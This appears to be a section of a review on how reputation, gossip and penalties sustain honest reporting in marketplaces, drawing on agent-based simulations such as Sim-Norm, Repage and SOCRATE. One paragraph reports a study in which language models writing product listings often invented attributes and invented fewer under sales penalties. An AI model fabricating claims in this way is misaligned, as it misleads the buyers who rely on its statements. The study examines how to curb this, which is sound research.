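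*The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* (Mahr and Csibra, 2021) measured both sides of the trade-off. In the first experiment, 427 people read short scenes in which two speakers contradicted each other about an event, such as the score of a basketball game. Speakers said "I saw that", "somebody told me that", or gave no source. Participants rated how much they believed each speaker, then learned that both were wrong and rated how much they blamed each for misleading them.

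On six-point scales, "somebody told me" scored 1.75 points lower than "I saw" for belief and 1.57 points lower for blame. Statements without a source scored about the same as "I saw". Speakers who cited an unspecified source therefore avoided a good deal of blame but lost a similar amount of credibility. Presenting the two accounts together may have widened the gap by inviting comparison.

Distrust of second-hand claims has some basis. Giardini, Fitneva and Tamm (2019), in *Someone told me*, asked 750 speakers of English, Italian, Estonian and Turkish to imagine being asked about something they knew first-hand, such as which of two daycare centres was better. In each language, about nine in ten chose a true answer. Those who chose a lie tended to choose one presented as hearsay. According to *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, hearsay is attractive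 because a gossiper can misstate the source as well as the content, and nobody can check an unnamed source.

Discounting reduces reach, because *q* counts only the partners that act on what they hear. Suppose 20 of the seller's 40 future buyers hear a signed warning and 16 act on it, so *q* is 40%. If the same 20 hear a rumour and only eight act on it, *q* is 20%, below the 28% needed for deterrence in the earlier example. But if the rumour spreads to all 40 and the same share act on it, *q* returns to 40%. Quattrociocchi and Conte's case for relayed reports depends on this extra circulation outweighing the loss of trust.

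A party with Sybil identities can avoid the trade-off. Marsili describes a network of over 400 fake news websites run by one man, Mike Adams. When readers discover that one site is unreliable, the others keep running, and a story on several of them seems to have independent support. The sender loses little by making such reports, and receivers find them credible, at least until somebody notices the common owner.

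### Should senders answer for their reports?

Retaliation costs the cheated buyer and the lying rival the same 1.5, so it discourages reports without making them more believable. The penalty for a false report costs the rival 2 and the buyer only 0.2. This is an argument for a marketplace that has the sender's name but conceals it from the seller, and that punishes false reports. An honest first-hand report would then cost its sender 0.45 and a dishonest one 2.25, enough to deter a lie worth 2.

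The scheme depends on how well the marketplace can tell true reports from false ones. In the formula, pₑ is the chance that others judge the report to be false, which they may do even when it is true. The seller has the delivery logs, so a buyer with a genuine complaint can lose the dispute. If such buyers lost two times in five, the expected penalty would be 1.6 and the concealed report would cost 1.85, slightly more than the original signed one. Buyers whose complaints are hard to prove would be the first to stop reporting.

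Penalties also discourage those who pass on warnings in good faith. Conte and Paolucci's simulations suggest that losing these warnings could do serious harm. As Squazzoni summarises them, undeserved bad reputations damaged norm-followers less than undeserved good ones or no reporting at all. However, the false reports in that model came from misread behaviour and copying errors, and rivals that choose their victims could do more harm.

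Artificial senders raise a further difficulty. Marsili argues that language models are currently outside the system of reputational incentives, because concern for their own standing plays no direct role in what they write. A penalty might still work through the developers and operators, who do have reputations to protect. Some evidence suggests that a penalty can also influence the models themselves. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace where language models wrote product listings and often invented attributes. The models invented far fewer when doing so reduced their sales and a note prompted them to reconsider whenever their rating fell. But these models were sellers, and a model can respond to falling sales without being a truthful reporter.

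Yang and colleagues wanted to find out whether a platform can steer sellers towards honesty without ever learning which claims are true. They designed a penalty to protect buyers while sparing honest sellers, and it involves neither investigating complaints nor punishing those who make them. The platform knows only what share of a seller's buyers complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. A penalty for every complaint would therefore hurt honest sellers too. Their rule first subtracts an allowance:

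penalty = severity × (1 + λ × reputation) × max(0, complaint rate − allowance).

With an allowance of about 7.5%, a seller with a 7% complaint rate is not penalised, and one with a 12% rate is penalised only for the 4.5 points above the allowance. Reputation runs from 0 to 1 and λ is about 3.6, so the rule treats excess complaints against a top-rated seller about 4.6 times as severely as those against a seller with the lowest rating. It is harsher on trusted sellers because buyers scrutinise them less and complain less often when misled. The platform can estimate the allowance from the sellers with the fewest complaints, provided that nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

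In the simulations, the rule left honest sellers unharmed, but it treats false complaints as random mistakes. A rival that organised enough false complaints could push an honest seller over the limit. The rule also needs many transactions per seller, because one buyer's report of a serious fraud does not give a meaningful complaint rate to compare with the allowance.

### Peer prediction

A marketplace could also reward honest reports. This is easy if the truth eventually becomes known, as it does with weather forecasts. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes a method for cases where it never does. A central office, called the center, compares each rater's report with another rater's report on the same product.

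Peer prediction pays a rater according to how well its report predicts another rater's report. Paying raters simply to agree would not work, because a buyer that had a bad experience with a highly rated seller would still expect the next buyer to have a good one, and would report "good" to match.

In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Raters have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. After a bad experience, the chance that the next rater has a good one is 54%. After a good experience, it is 71%. The center derives the relevant probabilities from the first rater's report, and the score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what the second rater actually says. A rater that had a bad experience and reports it can expect

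0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69.

If it claims that the experience was good, the center uses the wrong forecast, and the expected score is

0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75.

A rater does better by reporting honestly as long as the other rater is honest. The center can add a constant to make the payments positive, and multiply the scores to cover the effort of reporting or outweigh an outside interest.

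Compensating for retaliation in this way would be expensive. In the running example, a signed complaint costs 1.7 more than signed praise, which requires only effort. The two scores differ by just under 0.07 before rounding, so the center would have to multiply them by about 25 to cover that difference. The payment to a rater that truthfully reported a good experience would then vary by about 22, depending on the other rater's report. Miller and colleagues suggest averaging over several comparison raters to reduce this kind of risk.

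Peer prediction is also better suited to rating films or restaurants than to reporting cheats. It works because one rater's experience helps predict the next rater's, and Miller and colleagues warn that a seller that varies its quality strategically could break this connection. If a seller cheats selectively, so that one buyer's loss doesn't help predict the next buyer's experience, a true complaint earns no more than a false one. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an attempt to elicit honest grades that failed for this reason, since the score did not depend on what the grader had privately observed and so could not reward honesty.

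Honest reporting is also only one of several equilibria. If every rater in the example always says "good", the reports are useless, but each rater scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, which is higher than the average of about −0.63 when all are honest. A rater that switches to honest reporting alone would lower its own score. Sabater and colleagues see a similar danger in eBay's very positive ratings, which they describe as a "courtesy equilibrium" that weakens deterrence. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude for higher payments.

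The example also assumes that the raters and the center start with the same beliefs about product quality. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, relaxes this assumption. With a large enough pool of agents whose starting beliefs are representative, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, because a lie tailored to one agent no longer benefits the liar. This result does not rule out the equilibrium in which everyone says "good".

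### Costly reputation building

Peer prediction needs a center to run it. *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos, 2018) examines whether agents will pay to report when their only reward is help from other agents. In its model, 50 agents play the donation game, where a donation has benefit *b* = 5 and cost *c* = 1. After each encounter, the recipient pays a cost c_R to report what the donor did or stays silent. If it reports, the group judges the donor by a shared rule. Otherwise, the group guesses, with even odds, whether the donor gave.

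Donors can anticipate, with some error, whether a recipient will report. A strategy therefore specifies how an agent treats four kinds of recipient (good or bad, reporting or silent) and whether the agent reports when it is the recipient. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more.

Santos and colleagues compared all 16 rules that judge a donor by its act and the recipient's reputation. Stern Judging led to the most cooperation. Simple Standing came second, tied only with the version of itself that swaps the labels "good" and "bad". Image scoring and Shunning never produced more than 20% cooperation. Even Stern Judging and Simple Standing need anticipation, because it gives agents a reason to report. In a population where everyone defects, agents lose by reporting and gain nothing, so they stop. Agents that report, and that help only good recipients who also report, can then take over.

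Once they have, an agent that stops reporting loses much of the help it would otherwise receive. If donors misjudge a recipient's intentions 10% of the time, they help about 90% of good reporters and 10% of good silent agents. Silence therefore loses an agent help worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 per encounter as a recipient, far more than it would save if c_R were 0.2.

This arrangement can still erode because, when everyone reports, donors that help all good recipients do slightly better than donors that check for reporting, which sometimes refuse a reporter by mistake. As the donors that don't check spread, agents lose less by staying silent. Cooperation in the simulations falls as reporting costs or anticipation errors rise, although some survives under Stern Judging with c_R at 0.2 and errors of around 10%.

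The untraced rumour costs 0.25, only a little more than that, while the signed first-hand report costs nine times as much. But a sender that hides its identity to avoid retaliation may also forfeit its reward, since donors favour only those they expect to report. The opportunists in the simulation by Pan and colleagues likewise had to know who gossiped. Santos and colleagues recommend that platforms publicise members' past reviews, which would show the data seller who had complained. A marketplace could instead publish how many reports each buyer has filed without naming the targets. The model includes neither retaliation nor lying, so it does not show whether such a count would sustain cooperation, and buyers could inflate the count with trivial or false reports.

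## Simulations: how shared reports shift the cost of keeping a norm

A data seller that always delivers in full bears the cost of that norm alone if its competitors don't comply. In *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) measured this kind of disadvantage in a simulation called Sim-Norm and tested whether shared reports could reduce it.

### Sim-Norm

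Sim-Norm's agents look for food on a 10-by-10 grid. Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, rebuilt the program with small changes. That version has 50 agents, each starting with 40 units of energy, and 25 food items worth 20 units each. Whenever an agent eats an item, a new one appears elsewhere.

An agent standing on food picks it up, prepares it and eats it, which takes several turns. Otherwise it walks towards any free food it can see one cell away or smell two cells away. If there is none, it may attack a neighbour holding food. Failing that, it wanders at random. A step uses 1 unit of energy. In an attack, the attacker and the victim each lose 4 units, and the attacker gets the food if it has more energy than the victim. Agents that run out of energy die.

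In Hales's version of the "finders keepers" norm, each new item belongs to the nearest agent, and nobody should attack an owner eating its own food. Blind agents ignore the norm and attack any eater. Strategic agents also ignore it, but attack only eaters no stronger than themselves. Normative agents follow the strategic rule, except that they don't attack owners.

The norm benefits agents when all of them keep it. All-normative populations ended with an average strength (energy) of 5585, compared with 4727 for all-strategic and 4287 for all-blind populations. But when half the agents were normative and half strategic, the strategic agents averaged 5897 and the normative agents only 2634.

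Castelfranchi and colleagues then gave the norm-followers a memory. A follower that is attacked while eating its own food marks the attacker as a cheater. From then on, it treats the cheater as a strategic agent would, attacking whenever the cheater is no stronger than itself. The cheater is thus penalised by losing the protection of the norm. In the last version, followers also share their marks with any neighbours they have not marked as cheaters.

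| What followers know about cheaters | Cheaters' average strength | Followers' average strength |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5897 | 2634 |
| What they have experienced themselves | 5973 | 3764 |
| What they and their neighbours have experienced | 4968 | 4734 |

Memory alone helped the followers without hurting the cheaters. Sharing reports cut the gap between the two groups from 2209 to 234. The followers gained 970 and the cheaters lost 1005, so nearly all of the followers' gain came from the cheaters. Hales's version shows the same transfer, with followers gaining 1010 and cheaters losing 1012, although a gap of 437 remained. The number of attacks hardly changed in the original (4426 without sharing and 4448 with it), but followers made more of them and cheaters fewer.

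The transfer happens because sharing reduces the number of attacks needed to identify the cheaters. A follower that relies on its own experience has to suffer an attack from each cheater before it can respond, so 25 followers and 25 cheaters could mean 625 attacks. If news spread instantly, 25 would be enough, one for each cheater. In the simulation, news passes only between neighbours, so the true number lies somewhere in between. Each cheater therefore loses the norm's protection sooner, and each follower suffers fewer of the attacks that identify cheaters.

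Even so, sharing reports did not make the norm profitable. Followers got 4734, about the same as agents get when everyone is strategic and nobody keeps the norm, and well below the 5585 followers get without cheaters.

When norm-followers and cheaters were equal in number, the best strategy was to attack known cheaters only if they were no stronger than the attacker. When the groups were unequal, attacking cheaters regardless of strength worked better. Conte and Paolucci later let the agents reproduce. Squazzoni reports that norm-following was not stable over generations if the young had to identify the cheaters afresh. When the young inherited their parents' knowledge, followers reproduced faster than cheaters.

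### Bluffs and optimistic errors

All marks in the basic model are true. In a later version, Conte and Paolucci had followers keep a record of respectful agents as well as cheaters, and both records could be wrong. If a stronger neighbour does not attack, a follower may record it as respectful, although it may be a cheater that held back out of self-interest. Agents also make copying errors when they update their records, and a follower that hears contradictory reports picks one at random.

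Giardini and colleagues write that once cheaters bluff and optimistic errors spread, followers lose the whole advantage that reputation gave them. The norm again protects a cheater who has an undeserved good name. Followers also trust that cheater's reports, because they accept news only from agents they consider respectful. Undeserved bad names presumably did less harm, because each one exposes a single follower to attack but leaves the cheaters marked as cheaters.

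### Judging agents by their group

Hales tried to further reduce the number of attacks needed to identify cheaters by letting one agent's offence count against its whole group. Every agent belongs to a fixed, visible group, and followers mark groups instead of individuals. Five attacks are enough to identify all 25 cheaters if they form five groups of their own, and one is enough if they form a single group. The table gives Hales's results when followers share their marks.

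| What a mark applies to | Cheaters' average strength | Followers' average strength |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 4317 | 3880 |
| A group of five, formed at random | 4286 | 3820 |
| A group of five, all cheaters or all followers | 3906 | 4370 |
| Half the population, all cheaters or all followers | 3730 | 4559 |
| Half the population, after one cheater and one follower swap groups | 4146 | 3993 |

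Followers overtook the cheaters only when groups were uniform. In the last row, a single swap between two groups of 25 put the cheaters ahead again. Once the cheater in the followers' group attacks an owner, the victim marks the whole group, and its honest members lose their protection. When other followers attack these members, the members mark the attackers' group in return. Since marks are permanent, everybody soon behaves like a strategic agent, and sharing the marks only makes this happen faster.

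A data buyer would run the same risk if it avoided every seller that used a certain hosting company because one of them had cheated. It would learn quickly but also shun honest sellers. Marking a whole group is also a poor deterrent, because its members get the same treatment whether or not they keep the norm. Hales's simulation leaves out this effect because its agents never change their strategy.

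### Shutting a violator out of a network

Sim-Norm's followers can only retaliate against a cheater. *Friends No More*, by Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, simulates ostracism instead. Its example is Gnutella, a file-sharing network in which computers found one another through their neighbours and users could download files without offering any.

The simulation has 100 agents and runs for 1,000 rounds. To find a partner, an agent asks a neighbour for the names of that neighbour's neighbours, and may continue along a chain. The agents between the two partners are mediators. The partners then play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Violators always defect. Meek agents always cooperate and never punish. Enforcers also cooperate, but they block agents that defect.

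Suppose violator V reaches enforcer D through B and C, and cheats D. D blocks V and tells B and C. If B and C are also enforcers, they refuse to play with V and stop telling it who their neighbours are. V has then lost three partners and every route that ran through them. Some of those routes may have led to agents that have never heard of V, so V can lose access to more agents than the report reached.

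Violations fell as the share of enforcers rose. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues call the drop in the number of victims substantial, but they plot it for different networks and populations and give no overall percentage. The average number of violations across all agents fell only modestly, because violators that could no longer reach anyone else cheated one another, and each such game counted as two violations. This average therefore understates the benefit to agents that kept the norm.

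Isolation was often incomplete, because a violator is fully cut off only when all its neighbours block it, and meek neighbours never do. In random networks and in "small worlds" (regular networks with a few random links added), violators also found paths to one another. When a fifth of the agents were violators and all the others enforcers, violations rose slightly because the violators had only one another to play with.

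Enforcement worked better in tree-shaped networks, where each agent has one parent and any number of children. The paper does not establish why, but a likely reason is that a tree has only one path between any two agents, so a single enforcer can close off a whole branch.

Enforcers can also omit blocked agents when another agent asks them for their neighbours. This keeps meek agents from choosing a violator by accident. In random and small-world networks, it protected meek agents better than one-way blocking, especially when there were many enforcers. It made little difference in trees. A later paper by Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues likewise found fewer violations under stricter enforcement, and proved an upper limit on the number of violations when all agents behave in certain ways.

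*Friends No More* assumes that enforcers lose nothing by blocking and that agents never lie about past games. It leaves it to later work to relax these assumptions. Second-order free-riding therefore remains a problem, as Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues recognise in another paper.

The network is also fixed, so a violator cannot escape its neighbours. In *Localised Reputation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toman and Yorke-Smith (2021) let agents move, remember the last five defectors they met and ask others nearby for warnings. Cooperators flourished if gossip could travel faster than agents moved. Otherwise defectors could take over the whole population. The amount of information in the gossip made almost no difference. These agents pass on reports without error, and Toman and Yorke-Smith warn that in noisier conditions gossip might also keep cooperators from dealing with one another.

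### Gossip and fines in a public goods game

In *Punishment and Gossip* (2014), Giardini, Paolucci and colleagues compared reports with costly punishment in a public goods game. Each member of a group either puts 1 point into a pot or keeps it. The pot then triples, and all members get an equal share, including those that contributed nothing. A member that contributes gets back 0.6 of its own point in a group of five and 0.06 in a group of 50.

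Agents start with 50 points, join a new random group in each of 100 rounds, and leave the simulation if they run out of points. Some always contribute, some never do, and others react when more than a fifth of their group are known free-riders. Punishers pay either 0.2 or 1 to impose a fine of 2 or 5. Gossipers tell one another who the free-riders are. Under "Refuse", they sit out the round, neither paying in nor taking a share, though never twice in a row. Under "Defect", they stay in the group but keep their point.

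| Response to free-riders | Cooperation | Effect of group size |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 5 | reaches 100% | same result at all sizes |
| Fine of 2 that costs the punisher 1 | lowest of the four kinds of fine | lowest at every size |
| Gossip, then refuse | close to 70% on average | higher in small groups |
| Gossip, then defect | falls over time, faster with more gossip | falls at every size |
| Fines combined with gossip and refusal | reaches 100% in large groups, except when a fine of 2 costs 1 | combination works best in large groups |

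High fines beat gossip here largely because they eliminate the free-riders. Ten fines of 5 use up an agent's initial 50 points. The remaining free-riders never change their behaviour, so cooperation can reach 100% only when they are all gone, and gossipers cannot remove them. The 70% under Refuse is therefore a better result than the comparison with fines suggests, and the paper makes a similar point.

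Defecting fails because a gossiper cannot withhold its contribution from the free-riders alone. In a group of five, each contribution it withholds reduces the payoff of every other member by 0.6, including those that contributed. Other agents then count the gossiper as a free-rider and may defect as well. More gossip triggers more of these reactions. Image scoring has the same flaw because it also treats a justified refusal as a new offence.

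The evidence on group size is mixed. Giardini and colleagues describe a follow-up study in which gossipers earned the highest scores in groups of 25 if they could compare groups and move to a better one. They also cite a simulation by Suzuki and Akiyama in which cooperation emerged in groups of four but declined as groups grew, because agents knew the reputations of fewer members. In another simulation, by Vilone and co-workers, agents who could choose partners by reputation reached full cooperation within ten generations on one type of network, even in groups of 20. These models differ in other ways, but together they suggest that group size matters less when agents can choose their groups or partners.

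### When messages use up energy

*An Agent-based Simulation Approach to Comparative Analysis of Enforcement Mechanisms* (Balke, De Vos and Padget, 2013) simulates mobile phones that share the work of downloading a file. Each phone in a group fetches one part over the mobile network and sends it to the others over a short-range link, which uses less power. A phone saves even more power if it takes the others' parts and sends nothing.

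Balke and colleagues compared three remedies with no enforcement. In the first, each phone remembers who has cheated it and never works with them again. In the second, it also asks nearby phones about a possible partner. In the third, the system's owner adds "police" phones, which join groups and always do their share. When they find a cheat, they fine it three times what it gained. The researchers ran 23,400 simulations with up to 800 phones and measured average energy consumption, including the energy used for enforcement.

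Police and personal experience both reduced consumption. Police worked best when they made up 1 to 3% of the population. At 5% they caught slightly more cheats, but the extra energy they used outweighed the benefit. Shared reports raised average consumption above the level with no enforcement. Requests and answers drained the batteries, and the messages prevented little cheating where most phones were honest anyway.

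The reports were also unreliable, partly because of who sent them. Phones that acted only to save their own battery never answered requests, as second-order free-riding would predict. Honest phones answered truthfully, while malicious phones gave bad reports about every phone but themselves. In a population with equal numbers of honest and malicious phones, about half the answers would come from slanderers. Receivers accepted reports from sources they did not know, so early slander kept phones from working together and learning the truth first-hand.

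The result may not apply to every reputation system. Balke and colleagues tested a single design, with phones that rarely meet again and so have little chance to learn which sources to trust. The costs are specific to battery-powered phones. The simulation also favours the police by assuming that they never punish an innocent phone.

### Assumptions behind the results

Reports had a cost only in the simulation by Balke and colleagues. Santos and colleagues noted in 2018 that most studies of indirect reciprocity also treated reporting as free.

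| Model | Cost of sending | False reports | Violators that can change their behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Norm (Castelfranchi and colleagues) | none | only in a later version | none |
| Group marks (Hales) | none | none, but marks can be unfair | none |
| Ostracism (Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues) | none | none | none |
| Public goods (Giardini and colleagues) | none | none | none among constant free-riders |
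| Phone network (Balke and colleagues) | battery power | slander by malicious phones | phones that weigh gains against fines |

Sim-Norm assumes that messages are free, and Hales's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Sharing left each follower about 1,010 units better off after 2,000 cycles, or half a unit per cycle. A follower acts about once per cycle and collects its neighbours' marks each time. If collecting them had used up half a unit, which is half of what a single step uses, the follower would have gained nothing. Sharing would still have punished the cheaters, but without benefiting the followers.

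In most of these simulations, violators stay violators whatever happens to them. The results therefore show how reports protect agents that keep a norm and reduce what violators earn, but they do not test whether reports deter violations. Saam and Harrer (1999) argue in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies* that Sim-Norm's cheaters cannot violate the norm, because nobody has imposed it on them. In their view, the followers break the rule when they attack a known cheater that is eating its own food. When Saam and Harrer reran the model, they found that "finders keepers" reduced inequality only in fairly equal societies and increased it in most of the unequal ones.

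Simulations like these can establish that a mechanism could produce a result, and they let researchers change one condition at a time, as Hales did by swapping two agents. They cannot show how common those conditions are, and Hales did not try to check the model against a real society. The models also leave out retaliation, the largest of the cheated data buyer's costs, because no target finds out who reported it. Some market simulations do include retaliation.

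## Simulations: first-hand and relayed reports under retaliation

*Beyond Accuracy. Reputation for Partner Selection with Lies and Retaliation* (Pinyol, Paolucci and colleagues, 2008) simulates a market in which buyers ask one another about sellers but hesitate to vouch for an answer that might provoke retaliation. It compares buyers that can give only first-hand reports with buyers that can also pass on hearsay. Conte and Paolucci's theory predicts that hearsay will help, because a sender that only repeats what others say is less responsible for the claim.

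The buyers run on Repage, the architecture mentioned earlier for managing what an agent hears about others. A system that kept only one score per seller could not support the comparison, because a buyer could not separate its own evaluation of a seller from what it had heard from others.

### How Repage handles a report

Repage sorts evaluations by type and by role. The main types are the agent's own image of a target and the target's reputation. The role is either seller or informant, so a buyer can rate the same agent highly for its goods and poorly for its information. Each evaluation divides a total weight of 1 among five levels, from very bad to very good, and a separate number records how strongly the agent holds that evaluation. A buyer can be sure that one seller is mediocre while only faintly suspecting that another is excellent.

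In Repage, a buyer bases its image of a seller on its own purchases and other agents' first-hand reports, while relayed reports go into the seller's reputation. In an example from Sabater and colleagues, a buyer makes a couple of good purchases and then hears from four informants that the seller has a bad reputation. Repage keeps the good image and the bad reputation separate. ReGreT, an earlier system by Sabater, mixes what informants think with what they have heard, so its user can't tell the two apart.

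Before using a report, the buyer discounts it according to its opinion of the informant. If w₁ to w₅ are the weights that this opinion gives to the levels from very bad to very good, Repage multiplies the strength of the report by

(0w₁ + 1w₂ + 2w₃ + 3w₄ + 4w₅) / 5.

If the buyer considers an informant one fifth bad, one fifth neutral and three fifths good, the multiplier is (0.2 + 0.4 + 1.8) / 5 = 0.48, so the report counts at a little under half strength. A wholly very good informant gets 0.8 and a wholly very bad one gets 0. The buyer therefore ignores a known liar's report rather than inferring the opposite.

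The buyer updates an informant's record when it can compare a report with its own view of the seller. If the test purchase in the opening section's example goes well, the buyer rates the informant that praised the seller more highly, and then gives that praise more weight. Giardini and colleagues add that the buyer also raises its rating of the three agents that had spoken well of the informant and lowers its rating of the three that had criticised it. Repage stops passing on a change once it becomes small, to keep these effects from looping indefinitely.

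Only first-hand reports affect the record in this way. If an informant passes on a seller's bad reputation and the seller turns out to be excellent, the informant's standing does not suffer. This builds non-commitment into the program, but it also prevents receivers from learning from experience whose rumours to ignore.

The record can also mislead. If the data seller fills small trial orders in full and cheats on large ones, a buyer that received an honest warning may place a trial order, be satisfied, and lower its rating of the informant. Repage gives such a comparison less weight than a purchase, because it compares one opinion with another, but the honest informant still loses credibility.

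Another weakness of Repage is that weak evaluations quickly add up to near certainty when they agree. Repage combines evaluations by multiplying the weights they give to each level, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. An evaluation that gives every level the same weight therefore has no effect, which is a sensible way to treat complete uncertainty. But suppose a buyer trusts an unknown informant so little that it discounts the informant's warning to 28% "very bad" and 18% for each of the other levels. Ten such warnings combine to about 95% "very bad". That would be reasonable if ten separate buyers had sent them, but one rival with ten Sybil identities would have the same effect.

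### A market where unsure buyers keep quiet

Pinyol and colleagues simulated a market with 25 buyers and 100 sellers, where each seller had a stock of 50 units. Each run lasted 100 turns. They varied the share of good sellers from 1% to 50% and let up to 50% of informants lie. They ran each condition ten times, both with first-hand reports alone and with relayed reports as well.

Suppose buyer A asks buyer B about a seller, and B has an evaluation but is not very sure of it. If B can give only first-hand reports, it answers "I don't know", and A learns nothing. If B can also give relayed reports, it passes the evaluation on as hearsay: "people say this seller is good". A can then try the seller or ask someone else.

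B's answer falsely presents its own uncertain opinion to A as a rumour from others. If A repeats the rumour and B later hears it from a third buyer, B may take it as independent support for its opinion.

Relayed reports helped buyers most when good sellers were scarce. At the 1% level, only one of the 100 sellers is good. If each of the 25 buyers tries a seller at random, the chance that at least one of them finds the good seller is about 22%, so even a doubtful tip is valuable. The good seller also has only 50 units, enough to serve each buyer twice, so buyers have little time to become certain before telling others.

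When half the sellers were good, relayed reports made no difference. A buyer in that situation has little need for them, since picking at random gives it a 50% chance of success on the first attempt and an 88% chance of at least one success in three.

Relayed reports lost most of their advantage when half the informants lied. If liars say the opposite of what they know, an answer from a randomly chosen informant is no more reliable than a coin toss. Buyers can gradually identify informants that lie in first-hand claims, but Repage gives them no record for identifying those that lie when passing on hearsay. That probably explains part of the loss, though a high rate of lying would damage any form of advice.

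### What the comparison can establish

Pinyol and colleagues represented the fear of retaliation as a confidence threshold below which a buyer will not make a first-hand report. Buyers in this study fall silent because of that rule, not because they have suffered retaliation or worked out that they might. Banning relayed reports therefore reduces the flow of information by design. Giardini and colleagues nevertheless write that the study "showed" that the circulation of social knowledge soon stops if agents share only their own evaluations. The study shows only that this follows from the theory's assumption about fear, and does not confirm the assumption itself.

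The extra reports helped buyers when good sellers were rare and most informants were honest. The threshold did not guarantee this result, because the extra reports were the ones that senders trusted least and could have left buyers worse off by sending them to bad sellers. The finding is therefore evidence that uncertain information can be useful under those conditions.

The information may not have needed to take the form of hearsay. Repage can represent a weakly held evaluation, so B could in principle answer, "I think this seller is good, but I'm not sure." That answer would give A the same information and be more honest about its source. Comparing hearsay with hedged first-hand reports and with silence would show whether buyers gained from the sender's lack of commitment or from getting more information.

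A confidence threshold is also an odd way to represent retaliation by the target. The cheated data buyer has the files, so it can be entirely sure of its complaint. It would pass the threshold and speak openly, although the seller could still cut off a feed it depends on. A seller loses customers however confident the sender was, so it has a motive to retaliate either way. Low confidence matters if the danger comes from receivers, who may punish a sender whose advice proves wrong. In the earlier cost formula, the threshold is closer to the penalty for a mistaken report, pₑ × P, than to the target's retaliation, pᵢ × pᵣ × L.

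A stronger test would let buyers choose when to report and which claims to vouch for, with real losses if the target or a misled receiver retaliated. Researchers could then see whether buyers stop reporting, and whether hearsay leads them to start again.

### Hiding the source in an industrial district

Relayed reports can protect a sender further if nobody learns who sent them. Giardini, Di Tosto and Conte's *A model for simulating reputation dynamics in industrial districts* (2008) introduced SOCRATE, a simulation with this feature, to study product quality, the choice of partners and the isolation of cheats. An industrial district is a cluster of firms that trade with one another and whose owners and staff often know one another socially. The simulation is named after the Italian project that produced it. According to LABSS's *SOCRATE*, a description by the research group behind the project,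 the plan was to compare the simulated results with case studies of real firms.

Giardini and colleagues (2017) describe three layers of firms. Leader firms make the final product and buy from suppliers, which buy raw materials from a third group. Leaders and suppliers both look for partners whose quality is above average. A leader can test a supplier by buying from it or ask another leader for advice, but cannot do both at once, so a leader that asks gives up a chance to buy. After each purchase, the leader compares the product with the quality threshold and records the result. Firms may give true evaluations to help one another or false ones to hinder a competitor.

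In one version, firms share evaluations as images, and the receiver knows who made them. In the other, they share them as reputations, and the source stays hidden. Product quality was higher with hidden sources at the same percentage of cheating. When the researchers changed the number of firms in each layer to create fierce competition for good partners, hidden sources also gave the whole cluster higher profits.

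Hiding the source did not protect senders from the firms they criticised, because those firms posed no threat in either version. Leaders discuss suppliers only with other leaders, so a supplier never hears what they say about it. Giardini and colleagues have in mind retaliation against "untrustful informers" by firms that acted on their bad advice. When the source is hidden, senders can't be held responsible for what they report. That responsibility should discourage lies, yet the cluster did better without it.

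Retaliation may be part of the explanation because it spreads. Giardini and colleagues write that reputation also kept the social network from collapsing. If a misled firm punishes its informant, and the informant retaliates, both lose a source of advice about suppliers. Some of those feuds would start with honest mistakes, since a supplier that disappointed one firm may have served another well.

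The comparison also favours anonymity because it holds the percentage of cheating constant, which leaves out any extra lying that anonymity encourages. SOCRATE therefore shows that punishing informants can do more harm than good when it doesn't make them more honest, but it doesn't show whether a marketplace should give up punishment as a deterrent to lying.

*Cooperation Through Communication* (Di Tosto, 2009) compared sincere and insincere information in the same kind of district. It also reported an experiment that raises doubts about whether people retaliate. Participants played a memory game with hidden numbered cards, and could play alone or exchange messages about where the cards were. When a partner did not cooperate, they tended to stop communicating with that partner instead of retaliating. This is only indirect evidence, because the messages were about cards and harmed nobody's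 reputation. If firms behaved the same way, an unreliable informant would lose access to advice, a milder penalty than an attack on its business.

### Judging why the sender speaks

In both markets, a report's consequences depend mainly on whether it is accurate and who sent it. A receiver may also consider the sender's motive. If a data buyer warns a competitor about a seller, the competitor may wonder whether the buyer wants to keep the seller's best data for itself.

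*What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* (2023) simulates this kind of suspicion. Over 10,000 rounds, 200 agents meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. They start with roughly a 50% chance of cooperating, and are then more likely to cooperate with partners they think well of. After each meeting, an agent raises or lowers its opinion of its partner by 0.5 and tells that partner about its previous two partners. In some populations, agents always report truthfully, which represents a wish to protect the group. In others, they report that everyone defected, which represents selfish motives.

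Receivers can respond to gossip in three ways. They can accept all of it at face value. They can use a single reputation, becoming more willing to cooperate with senders they consider honest and less willing to cooperate with those they consider malicious. Or they can use a double reputation, which separates an agent's standing as a partner from its standing as a gossiper. A poor standing as a gossiper then reduces the weight of an agent's messages but does not affect whether others cooperate with it. The researchers set the probability that a receiver reads the sender's motive correctly.

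| Receiver's response | All gossip is true | All gossip is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Accept at face value | cooperation stays near its starting level | cooperation collapses |
| Single reputation | rises to 100% if receivers usually read motives correctly; collapses if they usually misread them | collapses if receivers ever read motives correctly; settles at about 35% if they never do |
| Double reputation | stays near its starting level however receivers read motives | stays near its starting level if receivers always read motives correctly; collapses if they never do |

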